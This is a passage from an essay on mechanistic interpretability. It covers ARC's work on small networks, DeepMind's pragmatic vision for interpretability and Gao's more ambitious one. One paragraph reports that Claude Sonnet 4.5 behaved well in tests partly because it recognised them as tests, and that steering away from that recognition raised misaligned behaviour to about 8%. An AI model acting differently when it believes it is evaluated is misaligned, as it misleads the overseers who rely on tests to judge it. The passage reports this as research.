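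The researchers believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 weights, which handles three numbers. Despite substantial effort, they failed to reach the same understanding of one with 432 weights, which handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out approximately what five of its 16 hidden units do. One of them tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Most of the other units have too many connections for this kind of analysis.

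ARC also built a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that does the same task with 99% accuracy, but the researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in it. They know a good method for the task but not the method the trained network uses. Language models do such tasks easily, so ARC says that fully understanding these small networks is practically a precondition for fully understanding a language model.

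Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published in December 2025, explains why the team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. The team thinks networks have some "legible structure" that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Interpretability researchers have succeeded in explaining the structure but have made little progress on the heuristics. The team accepts explanations that leave the heuristics out, and proposes to test claims by whether they help predict or change what a model does.

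The team gives an example from Anthropic, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of prompts to find a direction related to this recognition, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

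The example also shows the risk of partial understanding. Nanda's team notes that the direction might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the edit would have caused some of what the researchers observed. The team doubts this happened, but settling the question would require a better understanding of what the direction represents and how the model uses it.

Gao's *an ambitious vision for interpretability* defends the larger goal on similar grounds, arguing that someone who knows why a method works is more likely to know when it will stop working, including on future models that differ from today's. Gao compares working without that knowledge to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears. He says progress can be measured, and one measure he suggests resembles Paulo and Belrose's test of written labels. He says every existing method scores exactly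 zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones.

A reader who replied to the post asked what "fully understand" could mean. A large model has absorbed so much of the world's detail that nobody could hold enough of it in mind to answer whatever question might be asked about the model. Gao might say that a person only has to answer one question at a time, given long enough. The reader argued that being certain of even one answer would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model invalidates it, so the person would still have to account for all the detail. If Gao settles for well-supported answers instead, it is unclear how his aim differs from the pragmatic one.

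The reply is convincing about certainty, but some questions can be answered by examining much less of the network than others. Nine connections are enough to explain how a sparse model closes a string in ordinary code. To rule out an unusual comment earlier in the file making the model choose the wrong quotation mark, someone would have to examine everything else that can affect those connections.
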